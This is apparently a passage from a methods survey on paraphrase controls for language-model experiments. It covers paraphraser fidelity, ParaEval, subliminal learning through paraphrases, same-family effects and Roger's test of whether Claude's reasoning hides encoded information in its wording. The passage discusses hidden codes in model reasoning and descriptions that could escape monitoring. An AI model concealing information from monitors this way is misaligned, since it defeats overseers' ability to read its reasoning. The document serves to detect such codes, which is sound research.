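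### Human and model-written paraphrases compared

In the most direct comparison, *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated a 2020 crowdsourcing study by Larson and colleagues with ChatGPT in place of the workers. The task was to reword customers' questions to a bank so that a classifier could learn to recognise what a customer wants.

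Larson and colleagues chose ten kinds of request, such as asking for a balance or opening hours, with three example questions for each. Workers wrote five paraphrases of each question they saw. In some rounds, they also had to avoid taboo words, which earlier workers had overused. Cegin and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same questions and taboo words, with similar instructions.

| | Duplicates | Different words used | Average difference in sentence structure |
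|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 7% | 946 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT | 10% | 1,218 | 19.0 |
| Workers with taboo words | 1% | 1,487 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT with taboo words | 3% | 1,656 | 18.4 |

The last column compares paraphrases of the same kind of request. It counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's.

ChatGPT used more varied words and structures than the workers under the same instructions, though it repeated itself more often. The structural advantage is partly due to length, because ChatGPT wrote longer sentences, which have more grammar to edit. The list of taboo words made a larger difference than the choice of writer. It raised the workers' vocabulary by 57%, to well above ChatGPT's without the list. When given the list, ChatGPT still used a taboo word in 167 of 1,950 paraphrases with three taboo words and in 331 of 1,950 with six.

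ChatGPT cost about one six-hundredth as much as the workers, at their estimated rate of five cents per paraphrase.

The comparison provides less evidence about fidelity. One of the researchers checked every ChatGPT paraphrase, discussed doubtful cases with the others, and found no changes of meaning, but the team did not run the same check on the workers' paraphrases. The standard was also looser than a paraphrase control needs. For example, the researchers accepted a question about when a bank's employees arrive for work as a paraphrase of one about its opening hours. That is close enough for a classifier, which only has to recognise the topic, but employees may well arrive before the bank opens, so the two questions could have different answers.

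ChatGPT never replaced a name with an alternative, so "NY" stayed "NY", but the workers sometimes did. A quirk tied to a particular name would therefore have survived ChatGPT's paraphrasing more often than theirs. About 5% of ChatGPT's paraphrases had an odd, usually very formal, style.

Results for one model don't carry over to another. Cegin and colleagues tested Falcon-40B, an open model, with the same prompts. Without the taboo list, only 2,897 of its 5,850 paraphrases remained after they removed duplicates and faulty ones. Sometimes the model replied to the customer instead of paraphrasing the request, for example by asking which bank they meant.

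Current models are far more capable than either of these, so the error rates are out of date. More recent comparisons mostly concern original writing, so they give only indirect evidence about paraphrasing. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people and by language models on the same topics. The two groups varied nearly equally in meaning, with average distances between essays of 0.825 and 0.824. In style, the human essays were almost four times as far apart (0.348 compared with 0.089). Ten paraphrases from one model may therefore use many different words but share a single style, which Cegin and colleagues' word counts would not reveal.

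Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared texts by 240 people with texts by four ChatGPT models. All four models differed from people on every measure of vocabulary, and the newer ones differed most. Among the people, neither education nor being a native English speaker made a difference to how varied the vocabulary was. An experimenter who hires experts for their accuracy therefore shouldn't expect more varied wording as well.

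Given this evidence, a reasonable design has a prompted model write most of the paraphrases and an expert rewrite a sample of the same original texts. If the reader's score drops by about the same amount on both sets, the result probably doesn't depend on the model's style. The expert sample also protects against errors caused by training that the paraphraser and the reader share.

Researchers also need to check that people wrote the human paraphrases themselves. Cegin and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a writing task. If a control uses human paraphrases because they are meant to be independent of language models, the writers should work under supervision or at least be asked for their drafts.

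### ParaEval: one result with three paraphrasers

Janeiro and colleagues tested whether a result about wording holds when the paraphraser changes. They trained pairs of models on the same material, one in English and one in Spanish translation, so that both should have learned roughly the same things. The English model still scored higher on multiple-choice tests. The team suspected that the gap came from the scoring method, which picks the answer whose exact wording the model assigns the highest probability. A model can lose a point under this method because the test phrases the right answer in an unfamiliar way.

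Their method, ParaEval, gives every answer several wordings. For each question, Claude Opus 4.6 first answered in its own words, and the team kept that answer if it was correct. It then wrote up to five rewordings of each option, with instructions to vary the length, word order and vocabulary. A program removed duplicates, along with any paraphrase that matched a wording of a different option. Each option's score is then that of its best wording:

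score of an option = highest log-probability among its wordings

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. Right and wrong options are treated the same way, so having more wordings doesn't give the right answer an advantage.

For the back-translation control, the team trained another English model on text that had been translated into Spanish and back. Both English models were trained on the same content in the same language, so a difference in their scores should come from wording or translation errors.

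The team then repeated the analysis with paraphrases from GPT and Gemini. The table shows the absolute gap between each pair of models, in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Models and test | Standard scoring | Claude paraphrases | GPT paraphrases | Gemini paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, MMLU | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| English and Spanish, ARC-Challenge | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
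| English and Spanish, HellaSwag | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Original and back-translated English, ARC-Easy | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Original and back-translated English, HellaSwag | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The first three rows are for models with 3 billion parameters and the last two for models with 1 billion.

Janeiro and colleagues found that Claude, GPT and Gemini paraphrases all reduced the gap on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and the back-translation control gives good evidence that wording alone can create a gap. But the GPT and Gemini paraphrases barely reduced the gap on HellaSwag in English and Spanish, so the paper's conclusion that all three paraphrasers give "the exact same gap-reducing trend" doesn't hold there. For the largest models, Claude's paraphrases reduced that gap from 1.6 points to 0.5, while GPT's reduced it only to 1.4 and Gemini's to 1.5. An experimenter using only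 Claude would have overestimated how much of the HellaSwag gap was due to wording.

The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the paraphraser. Rewording only the correct answers on HellaSwag raised the smallest English model's accuracy from 44.5% to 48.0% with Gemini's paraphrases, 50.2% with Claude's and 59.0% with GPT's.

ParaEval also differs from a paraphrase control in keeping only the best wording, which suits its purpose of testing whether a model knows a fact in any form. A control usually averages over paraphrases, because it is meant to measure what happens when the original wording is gone. When Janeiro and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the same paraphrases, the gap on ARC-Challenge grew from 1.9 points to 6.0. So the paraphrasers' agreement under the best-wording rule doesn't guarantee that they would agree under an average.

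The instruction to vary length produced very short paraphrases, some of which lost content. One Spanish option stating that something is "made of cells" became "cells". Another paraphrase turned "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" into "Streak test", which adds knowledge by supplying the technical name. Experimenters who rewrite study guides or instructions should ask for paraphrases about as long as the original, and test the effect of length separately.

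### When the paraphraser refuses, shortens or cannot understand

Models rarely refuse to paraphrase ordinary material. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model to paraphrase 53,966 test questions, and it refused 31, or about 0.06%, typically because of explicit content. The rate could be much higher for texts about violence, weapons or hate speech. Because the refused texts are not a random sample, the experimenter should report them and exclude them from every arm of the comparison.

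Putting the original back when a paraphrase fails biases a paraphrase control towards finding no quirk. Suppose the whole gain comes from a quirk, and good paraphrases remove it completely. If 30% of the texts keep their original wording, the retained share of the gain will be about 0.3 instead of 0. Chataigner and colleagues put the original back when no candidate passed their filters, which kept their test sets complete.

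Models tend to condense long texts when paraphrasing them, merging similar points and dropping repetition. Some hardly do the task at all. One researcher found it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long mathematical reasoning, and used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Comparing the word counts of the original and the paraphrase will catch the worst cases.

Paraphrasing a text one section at a time makes it harder for a model to leave things out, but the sections stay in the same order, and a section that refers to "the second method" may not make sense on its own. A good compromise is to show the model the whole document and ask it to rewrite one section at a time. A separate arm of the experiment can then reorder the sections.

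Repeated rewriting makes such losses more likely. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) put summaries of research ideas through up to four successive rewrites, using four instructions: a general paraphrase, a simplified version for non-experts, a brief summary and a detailed technical version. The researchers never used the same instruction twice in a row, to prevent excessive compression or added information. Even so, a brief summary is unsuitable as a paraphrase control because it leaves things out by design.

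Formulas, technical terms, code and quotations often can't be reworded, and sometimes an ordinary phrase can't either. Janeiro and colleagues found an example in a question asking which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase had turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. The meaning was the same, but the option was no longer a pair of terms. Experimenters should mark such passages before rewriting starts and report what share of the text they make up.

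A person may also be unable to paraphrase a text because they don't understand it. The first step is to give it to a specialist in the subject. If the specialist can rewrite it, the difficulty was technical. If several specialists cannot, yet the text still raises the reader's score, the failure is worth reporting, because the reader is getting something from the text that people cannot find in its ordinary meaning. This happened with the garbled descriptions in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs.

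A person's failure to understand a text isn't proof of a quirk, since the text might use an unfamiliar shorthand that people could learn. But dropping the text from the experiment would remove the case the control is meant to find. Using a prompted model to paraphrase such text is risky because it will usually return fluent prose whatever it receives. It may invent a meaning for a garbled sentence, and the resulting drop in score would have no clear interpretation.

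### Instructions and blinding

Every paraphraser in an experiment should get the same written instructions, whether it is a person or a model. For a typical study guide, they might be:

- Rewrite the text so that it has the same meaning in different words, with new sentence structures.
- Keep every fact, number, condition and exception, and the same degree of certainty.
- Don't add explanations or correct mistakes. Report any mistakes separately.
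- Keep the length within 10% of the original.
- Leave the marked terms, formulas and quotations as they are.
- Mark any passage that you cannot understand, and don't guess.

The paraphraser shouldn't see the test questions or the reader's scores. Someone who knows the questions may make the relevant facts clearer than they were in the original text.

Human writers also shouldn't know which text was optimised. A writer who expects a hidden quirk may look for odd phrases in the optimised guide and change it more heavily than the plain guide, losing more of its meaning. The optimised guide's score would then drop further even if it had no quirk, and subtracting the plain guide's loss would not correct for this because the two were edited differently. A writer who hopes to show that the optimised guide is sound could produce the opposite error by staying close to its wording.

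To blind the writers, a colleague removes titles and file names that reveal the source, mixes optimised and plain texts in random order, and gives each writer some of both. Optimised texts may still be recognisable from their style, so the experimenter should ask the writers afterwards to guess which texts were optimised. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding failed, and the experimenter should check whether the writers changed the optimised texts more than the others. The instructions for a prompted model should also not mention quirks, optimisation or the purpose of the experiment.

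## Paraphrasers from the same model family

Experimenters often choose a paraphraser closely related to the reader model. Lanham and colleagues apparently had a single model write, paraphrase and read the reasoning. Denamganaï's paraphraser came from the same family as the writer copy, and Fabien Roger had one Claude model paraphrase another's reasoning. A same-family paraphraser shares a base model, a developer or training data with the writer or the reader. This can make the reader look less dependent on wording than it is.

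A paraphraser from the same model family may keep the quirk. Suppose a study guide opens with a stock phrase that raises the reader's score. The paraphraser may also tend to use that phrase, so it leaves it in place or removes it and uses it again two sentences later.

The paraphraser may also add its own style. It removes the stock phrase but rewrites the rest of the guide in sentence patterns that the reader model handles well because the reader model writes that way too. The new style then offsets the effect of removing the phrase.

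In both cases the score hardly falls, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the gain came from the meaning. The two cases need different remedies, because a heavier rewrite may remove a quirk that the paraphraser kept, but it also gives the paraphraser more room to add its own style.

### Subliminal learning

The clearest evidence that a paraphraser can leave a trace of itself in a faithful paraphrase comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

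Lists of numbers have no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether the same thing happens when the teacher may only reword sentences. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes magnify objects. The teacher had instructions to love a particular animal, and separate instructions to preserve the original intent and keep its own views out. It paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times.

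GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, such as "ocean" and "swim" for dolphins. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, for ten epochs on 10,000 pairs of original sentences and the teacher's paraphrases. They trained a second student on paraphrases from a neutral teacher with no favourite animal. Both students answered each of 50 questions about their favourite animal 200 times.

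The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the animal-loving teacher's student named that animal than the neutral teacher's student did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

For the last column, Claude wrote 1,000 sentences attacking dolphins and 1,000 attacking eagles. A teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased the attacks on dolphins, and its student still came to prefer dolphins. Frequent mentions of the animal don't explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences didn't significantly change the student's preference rates (31.8% to 34.4% for dolphins and 14.0% to 13.5% for eagles).

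Unfaithful paraphrases could explain the shifts of 13 and 18 points. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score samples of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases again, and it rejected only 1% to 2% of those that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Among the rejected paraphrases of hostile sentences, the team found seven that softened or reversed an attack on dolphins and two that did so for eagles. In one, "brutal predators" became "fierce hunters". Nine cases are probably too few to explain shifts that large. However, people did not check the fidelity of the accepted paraphrases in general, and both judges came from the same developer as the paraphraser, so they may have missed the same subtle changes.

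The team also found that "countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. A change like this barely affects what a sentence means, and a student could easily learn it. But the study doesn't establish which features carried the preference, and this one may not have contributed.

### From training to reading

The result shows that a strict fidelity check can pass text that still carries a paraphraser's trait. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary paraphrase controls.

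The trait belonged to the paraphraser, so the experiment is about the style that paraphrasing adds. The original sentences came from Claude and presumably had some of its habits, but the team didn't test whether those survived paraphrasing.

The student also trained on the paraphrases, while the reader in a paraphrase control only reads a text with its weights fixed. A feature too faint to affect one reading may have a large effect when training repeats it thousands of times. Even in training, the effect depends on the method. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which subliminal learning appeared reliably only with low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The 19-point shift for dolphins therefore doesn't predict how many points a related paraphraser would add to a reader's exam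 score.

Gisler and colleagues measured a preference, whereas a paraphrase control usually measures how well a model does a task. This difference may matter less because *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that subliminal learning can also pass on abilities. For example, student models got better at counting letters, but the effect was sensitive to the details of the experiment.

Teacher and student were always the same model in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, so it also can't show whether an unrelated student would have picked up the preference. Research on number sequences suggests that it often would, but much more weakly. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer largely required teacher and student to have the same base model. More recent experiments have found exceptions:

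- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on one million number sequences from a Qwen model with instructions to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run, although smaller experiments with two runs showed the same gap.
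- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer of preferences for trees and colours between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture.

A shared base model doesn't guarantee transfer either. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained students on numbers from teachers with the same base model. Transfer was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the strongest example, about 78% of a Qwen student's answers named Donald Trump after it learned from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% after it learned from an ordinary teacher.

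*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer between models. Instructing a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a certain direction. Applying the same shift to a copy of the model makes the copy better at predicting the instructed model's text, even when that text is unrelated to the animal. A student trained on this text can therefore reduce its prediction errors by moving in that direction. The shift improved predictions of another model's text less reliably, which suggests that part of it is specific to each model. If this is right, a reader related to the paraphraser has more opportunity than an unrelated one to pick up its traces, at least when it trains on the text.

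### Existing quirks

Related paraphrasers plausibly preserve more of a quirk than unrelated ones, but the evidence is indirect. None of the studies cited here gives the same optimised text to both a related and an unrelated paraphraser and compares how much of a known quirk survives.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result on an existing trait. An OpenAI model paraphrased training text that carried hidden preferences from Google's Gemma-3. Students trained on the paraphrases still showed the preference in 36% of their answers on average, compared with 56% without paraphrasing and under 1% with clean text. So a trait can survive a paraphraser from another developer. Some of the paraphrased answers were only a few words long, which left little to change, and longer text might have lost more of the preference.

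The team had no Gemma paraphraser for comparison, but their results allow a rough check for added style. If the OpenAI paraphraser had added a style that made the text more effective on related models, the two OpenAI students should have kept more of the preference than the other two, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. They did not keep more: the average rate fell from 58% to 36% for the OpenAI students and from 53% to 36% for the others.

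Denamganaï's experiment is closer to a paraphrase control, because the reader copy did no further training on the paraphrases. But the evidence that the reader prefers its partner's vocabulary is weak, since the difference was only about twice its uncertainty.

### Style that survives rewriting

A related paraphraser is more likely to keep a quirk if models in one family write alike. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found patterns of vocabulary and grammar that were generally unique to one family. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time with models from four different families, and 59.8% of the time with four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would have given 25%. Models in the same family are therefore harder to tell apart,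 but their writing still differs somewhat.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model's text stays recognisable after another model rewrites it. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers in three ways, and the team trained a new classifier on each set of rewrites. Random guessing among the five models would be right 20% of the time.

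| Version of the answers | Source identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The classifiers may have relied on content, so this result doesn't prove that style survives paraphrasing. ChatGPT tended to give background and detail, while Claude kept to the main points. A faithful paraphrase or translation preserves that difference. Because the classifiers were trained on the rewritten answers, they could learn any remaining difference in style or content.

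A classifier trained only on the originals and then tested on the paraphrases would better show how much of the original style remains. Having every model write up the same list of facts would also help, because their texts would differ less in content. Even then, a feature that a classifier can recognise may have no effect on a reader's score.

Layout can also survive paraphrasing. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with placeholders and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, the classifier still identified the source 73.1% of the time. A paraphraser from an unrelated model family may also leave this formatting in place.

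### Added familiarity

Paraphrasers also add new features to a text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite human-written texts and ran classifiers that predict an author's characteristics from the writing. After the rewrite, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older and had stronger moral concerns. This shows that rewriting changes style in a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that the new style helps a reader model.

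One experiment suggests that training a small model on paraphrases from a larger model in the same family can improve its accuracy. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Gemma models on human-written worked solutions to competition maths problems. They then had the larger Gemma-2-27B paraphrase those solutions without adding details, and trained the small models on the paraphrases instead. Accuracy on new problems rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B.

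Chandra and colleagues think the paraphrases worked better because they were closer to what the small models would write themselves. Their evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. The drop is small, and the paraphraser may also have made the explanations clearer.

The benefit wasn't limited to the paraphraser's own family. On a set of programming problems, Gemma's paraphrases raised the accuracy of all three students:

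| Student | Human solutions | Gemma's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 46% |

The smaller gains are weaker evidence than Qwen's 18-point gain. They amount to only 10 or 12 of the test's 200 problems, and the team reported the best score that each model reached during training.

As with subliminal learning, the students trained on the text, so the sizes of these gains don't carry over to a model that only reads it. But the result raises the possibility that language models find text by any language model easier to use than text by people. If so, an unrelated paraphraser could also add familiarity, and switching from a related paraphraser to an unrelated one wouldn't remove this effect. This would mainly affect controls on texts written by people, because text by a model already has much of that familiar style.

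### A crossed design

An experimenter can test for family effects directly by using two paraphrasers from different families and a reader from each. Each paraphraser rewrites the same optimised text under the same instructions, and each reader takes the test with each version.

The invented study guide can serve as an example. The guide was optimised for reader A, which scored 60% with the plain guide and 80% with the optimised one. The earlier paraphrase score of 72% came from a paraphraser in family B. Suppose the other scores are as follows:

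| | A's paraphrase | B's paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 79 | 72 | 7 |
| Reader B | 66 | 67 | −1 |

An experimenter who used only A's paraphraser would get a retained share of 0.95 (19/20) and probably conclude that wording hardly mattered, but with B's paraphraser the share is 0.6.

Reader A's scores alone don't show that family is the reason, because A's paraphraser might simply be more accurate. But then reader B should also do better with A's version, and it does slightly worse. The interaction measures how much the effect of changing the paraphraser depends on the reader:

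interaction = (79 − 72) − (66 − 67) = 8 points

A positive interaction means that the readers do better with paraphrases from their own families than the general quality of the paraphrases would predict. It doesn't show how much each family contributes. For example, the same scores could mean that reader A gains 7 points from its relative and reader B gains 1, if the two paraphrasers are equally good, or that each reader gains 4, if the paraphrases from A's relative are 3 points better for readers in general. A third reader from another family would help to decide between these explanations, because its scores show which paraphraser is better for a reader related to neither.

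Another possible explanation, unrelated to model family, is that paraphraser A changed less of the text. A light rewrite would keep a quirk that only reader A can use, which would help reader A but not reader B. The experimenter should therefore compare how much of the text each paraphraser changed.

A stronger test is to repeat the experiment with a guide optimised for reader B. If A's paraphraser keeps quirks because it rewrites lightly, it should also keep reader B's quirk, so reader B should do better with A's version. If relatedness is the cause, reader B should do better with the version by the paraphraser from its own model family.

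Moore and Shah's experiment on mathematical statements used part of this design. Two models each worked from their own English versions and from the other's, and each did better with its own. A family effect would produce this pattern, but each model may instead have been using hints it had carried over from the formal statements.

### Separating a kept quirk from an added style

The interaction can't show whether A's paraphraser kept a quirk or added a style that helps reader A. The plain guide has no quirk to keep, so paraphrasing it as well can separate these two explanations. If the paraphraser adds a helpful style, it should raise the score on the plain guide too.

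In the earlier example, reader A's score fell from 60% to 57% when the paraphraser, now called B, rewrote the plain guide. The table gives two possible results for A's own paraphrase of the same guide.

| Reader A's score | A's paraphrase | B's paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised guide | 79 | 72 | 7 |
| Plain guide, if A's paraphraser mainly keeps the quirk | 59 | 57 | 2 |
| Plain guide, if A's paraphraser adds a helpful style | 64 | 57 | 7 |

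If the plain guide scores 64%, A's paraphraser gives reader A the same 7-point advantage on both guides. Nothing is left for a kept quirk to explain. If it scores 59%, only 2 of the 7 points appear on the plain guide, and the other 5 are specific to the optimised one:

advantage specific to the optimised guide = (79 − 72) − (59 − 57) = 5 points

This matches the 5 points that the earlier calculation attributed to the optimised wording. B's paraphraser removed them and A's kept them.

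The experimenter can also correct the retained share if A's paraphraser added a style, but not if it kept the quirk. With the paraphrased plain guide as the baseline, the retained share for B's paraphraser is 0.75, as before. For A's paraphraser, it is (79 − 64)/20, also 0.75, if the paraphraser added a style, and (79 − 59)/20, or 1, if it kept the quirk. Subtracting the plain guide's score can't correct for a quirk that the paraphraser kept, so in that case the experimenter needs a different paraphraser or a rewrite that changes more.

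The method assumes that an added style helps by the same number of points on both guides. It may help less on the optimised guide, because a writer model from family A may already have used that style throughout. Reader B should also read both paraphrases of the plain guide. If B also gains 7 points from A's version, the added style probably helps models in general, and may just be clearer writing.

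### Using several unrelated paraphrasers

When a full crossed design is too expensive, the simplest precaution is to use paraphrasers from several developers, none of them related to the writer or the reader. A quirk would then survive in every version only if all the paraphrasers tended to preserve it.

One proposal for training natural language autoencoders is to pass each description through one of several unrelated paraphrasers before it reaches the reader copy. A code that depended on particular words would then earn little reward, so the two copies would be less likely to develop one.

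The drawback is that a later paraphrase test would reveal less, because training would have favoured any code that survives paraphrasing. Such a code could use false details with a private meaning, such as the market and the mirror in Dingeto's stories. Keeping one paraphraser out of training for the final test would help detect a code fitted to patterns in the other paraphrasers' wording, but not one made of false details.

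It is also hard to know which models are unrelated, because many developers train their models on text from other companies' models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models from Meta's Llama family and Google's Gemma family on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A paraphraser and a reader from different developers could therefore write in much the same style because they learned it from the same third model.

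In another test, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without one of the six models, then checked which of the other five it attributed that model's answers to. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT was the closest to Grok in style among the models tested. That similarity couldn't be inferred from a list of developers. The result doesn't mean the two were nearly identical, because the classifier had to choose one of the five, and a classifier trained on both could tell them apart 97.7% of the time.

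Experimenters can look for models whose developers document the base model and training data, but few developers publish a complete account. Experimenters can also measure the reader's perplexity on each paraphrase. If one model's paraphrases consistently have lower perplexity than another's, their style is probably more familiar to the reader. Simple or repetitive text also has low perplexity, so the comparison should use paraphrases of the same originals. Paraphrases that people write without help from a model provide a comparison that doesn't depend on knowing any model's history.

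The experimenter should report the score for each paraphraser separately. Suppose reader A scores 79% with a related paraphraser and 72%, 71% and 73% with three others. The average, about 74%, hides the gap between the related paraphraser and the others. Dropping the 79% would hide it too, and that gap is the evidence that the choice of paraphraser matters.

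## How much the wording must change, and what that costs in meaning

Comparing two paraphrasers fairly requires measuring how much of the text each one changed. The same measurement shows whether a paraphrase differs enough from the original to test anything.

The most common measure is the share of n-grams in the paraphrase that also occur in the original. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "open the valve" is a 3-gram. Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the paraphrase. The length ratio is the number of words in the paraphrase divided by the number in the original.

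Here are two paraphrases of one instruction:

- Original: "Do not open the valve until the pressure falls below 2 bar."
- Light paraphrase: "Keep the valve closed until the pressure falls below 2 bar."
- Heavy paraphrase: "Open the valve only once the pressure has dropped under 2 bar."

| Measure | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 2-grams | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
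| Shared 5-grams | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Edit distance | 4 words | 7 words |
| Length ratio | 11/12 (0.92) | 12/12 (1.00) |

The light paraphrase has ten 2-grams, from "Keep the" to "2 bar", and seven of them occur in the original. It makes four edits, replacing "Do" with "Keep", deleting "not" and "open", and inserting "closed". The heavy paraphrase changes more of the wording, but also some of the meaning. Someone could read it as an order to open the valve when the pressure allows, which the original did not give.

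No single measure is enough, so it is best to report at least one short n-gram measure, one long one and the length ratio. Long n-grams break easily, so a program that replaced every fifth word would leave no 5-gram intact while keeping 80% of the words in their original order. Edit distance counts a moved sentence as a large change because every word has to be deleted and reinserted, even though nearly all its n-grams survive. A length ratio near 1 can hide a lost fact if the paraphraser added padding elsewhere.

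### Why low overlap is not enough

The heavy paraphrase shares no 5-gram with the original, but it is still a single sentence, mentions the valve before the pressure, and ends with "2 bar". If a reader model scores higher when the key number comes last, the paraphrase will not remove that effect. Overlap can miss such effects because it weights every word equally, while an effect may depend on a single word.

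An experimenter can't check directly whether a paraphraser removed an unknown quirk. The alternative is to add a known one, called a planted signal, and check whether the paraphraser removes that. Suppose the experimenter suspects that a reader does better when each part of a study guide opens with a stock phrase. The reader scores 60% with a guide that lacks the phrase and 70% once the experimenter has added it, so the signal is worth 10 points. (If the score had not moved, the signal would be useless for this test.) The paraphraser then rewrites both guides, and the reader scores 58% without the planted phrase and 64% with it. Six of the 10 points are left:

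share of the signal removed = 1 − (64 − 58) / (70 − 60) = 0.4

Paraphrasing a version of the guide that lacks the planted phrase controls for the general harm of paraphrasing. The result applies only to signals of the same type, in this case stock phrases. A paraphraser that removes 40% of a stock phrase's effect may remove all of the effect of sentence structure and none of the effect of layout, so the experimenter should plant several kinds of signal.

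### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger of Anthropic tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored useful information in the wording of its reasoning. For example, a model could record an intermediate result by writing a numbered list instead of a bulleted one, and use that choice later.

Giving the model a paraphrase of its own reasoning would not have settled the matter. Most of the reasoning ended with the answer, and an unfamiliar format could lower accuracy by itself, as the marked blocks had done. Roger instead trained new models to reason in the paraphrased style:

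1. He collected 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers on maths problems.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them at a temperature of 1, with instructions to follow certain rules that would make the style uniform. Roger discarded the roughly 10% of cases in which the length changed by a quarter or more.
3. He fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
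4. Both copies solved problems from the MATH set, writing their own reasoning as they went.

The copy trained on paraphrases was only about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on the original wording, which suggests that the wording carried little of the reasoning. A model without reasoning scored over 50 points lower. A somewhat weaker model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering also did poorly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from having more text to process.

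The gap also stayed small when Roger trained four weaker base models, although all four scored much lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model. It was slightly larger when the paraphraser worked on one chunk of reasoning at a time. This is weak evidence of a code, because the chunked paraphrases had a less consistent style and Roger did not discard the ones whose length had changed.

The paraphrases he printed show how a uniform style can change the meaning. In one example, the original reasoning contains a correct trigonometric value, followed by a suggestion to double-check it. In the paraphrase, "This is wrong" comes before the check of the same value. The paraphraser had replaced various expressions of doubt with one stock sentence, which erased the difference between checking a step and rejecting it.

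The gap between the two copies can be small even when there is a code, either because the paraphrases kept the code or because neither copy learned it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that a base model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples, even if the code was useful to the model that wrote them. The two copies would then perform equally well whatever the paraphraser did.

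Anthropic used the method again in February 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on paraphrased reasoning again did not reduce performance. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was at that time the only leading developer to have published such a test.

### From a small gap to an upper limit

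Roger argued that the paraphrases must have removed a reasonable share of the original wording, and that this is enough to put a limit on how much the wording could have contributed. He did not claim that they had removed every trace of it.

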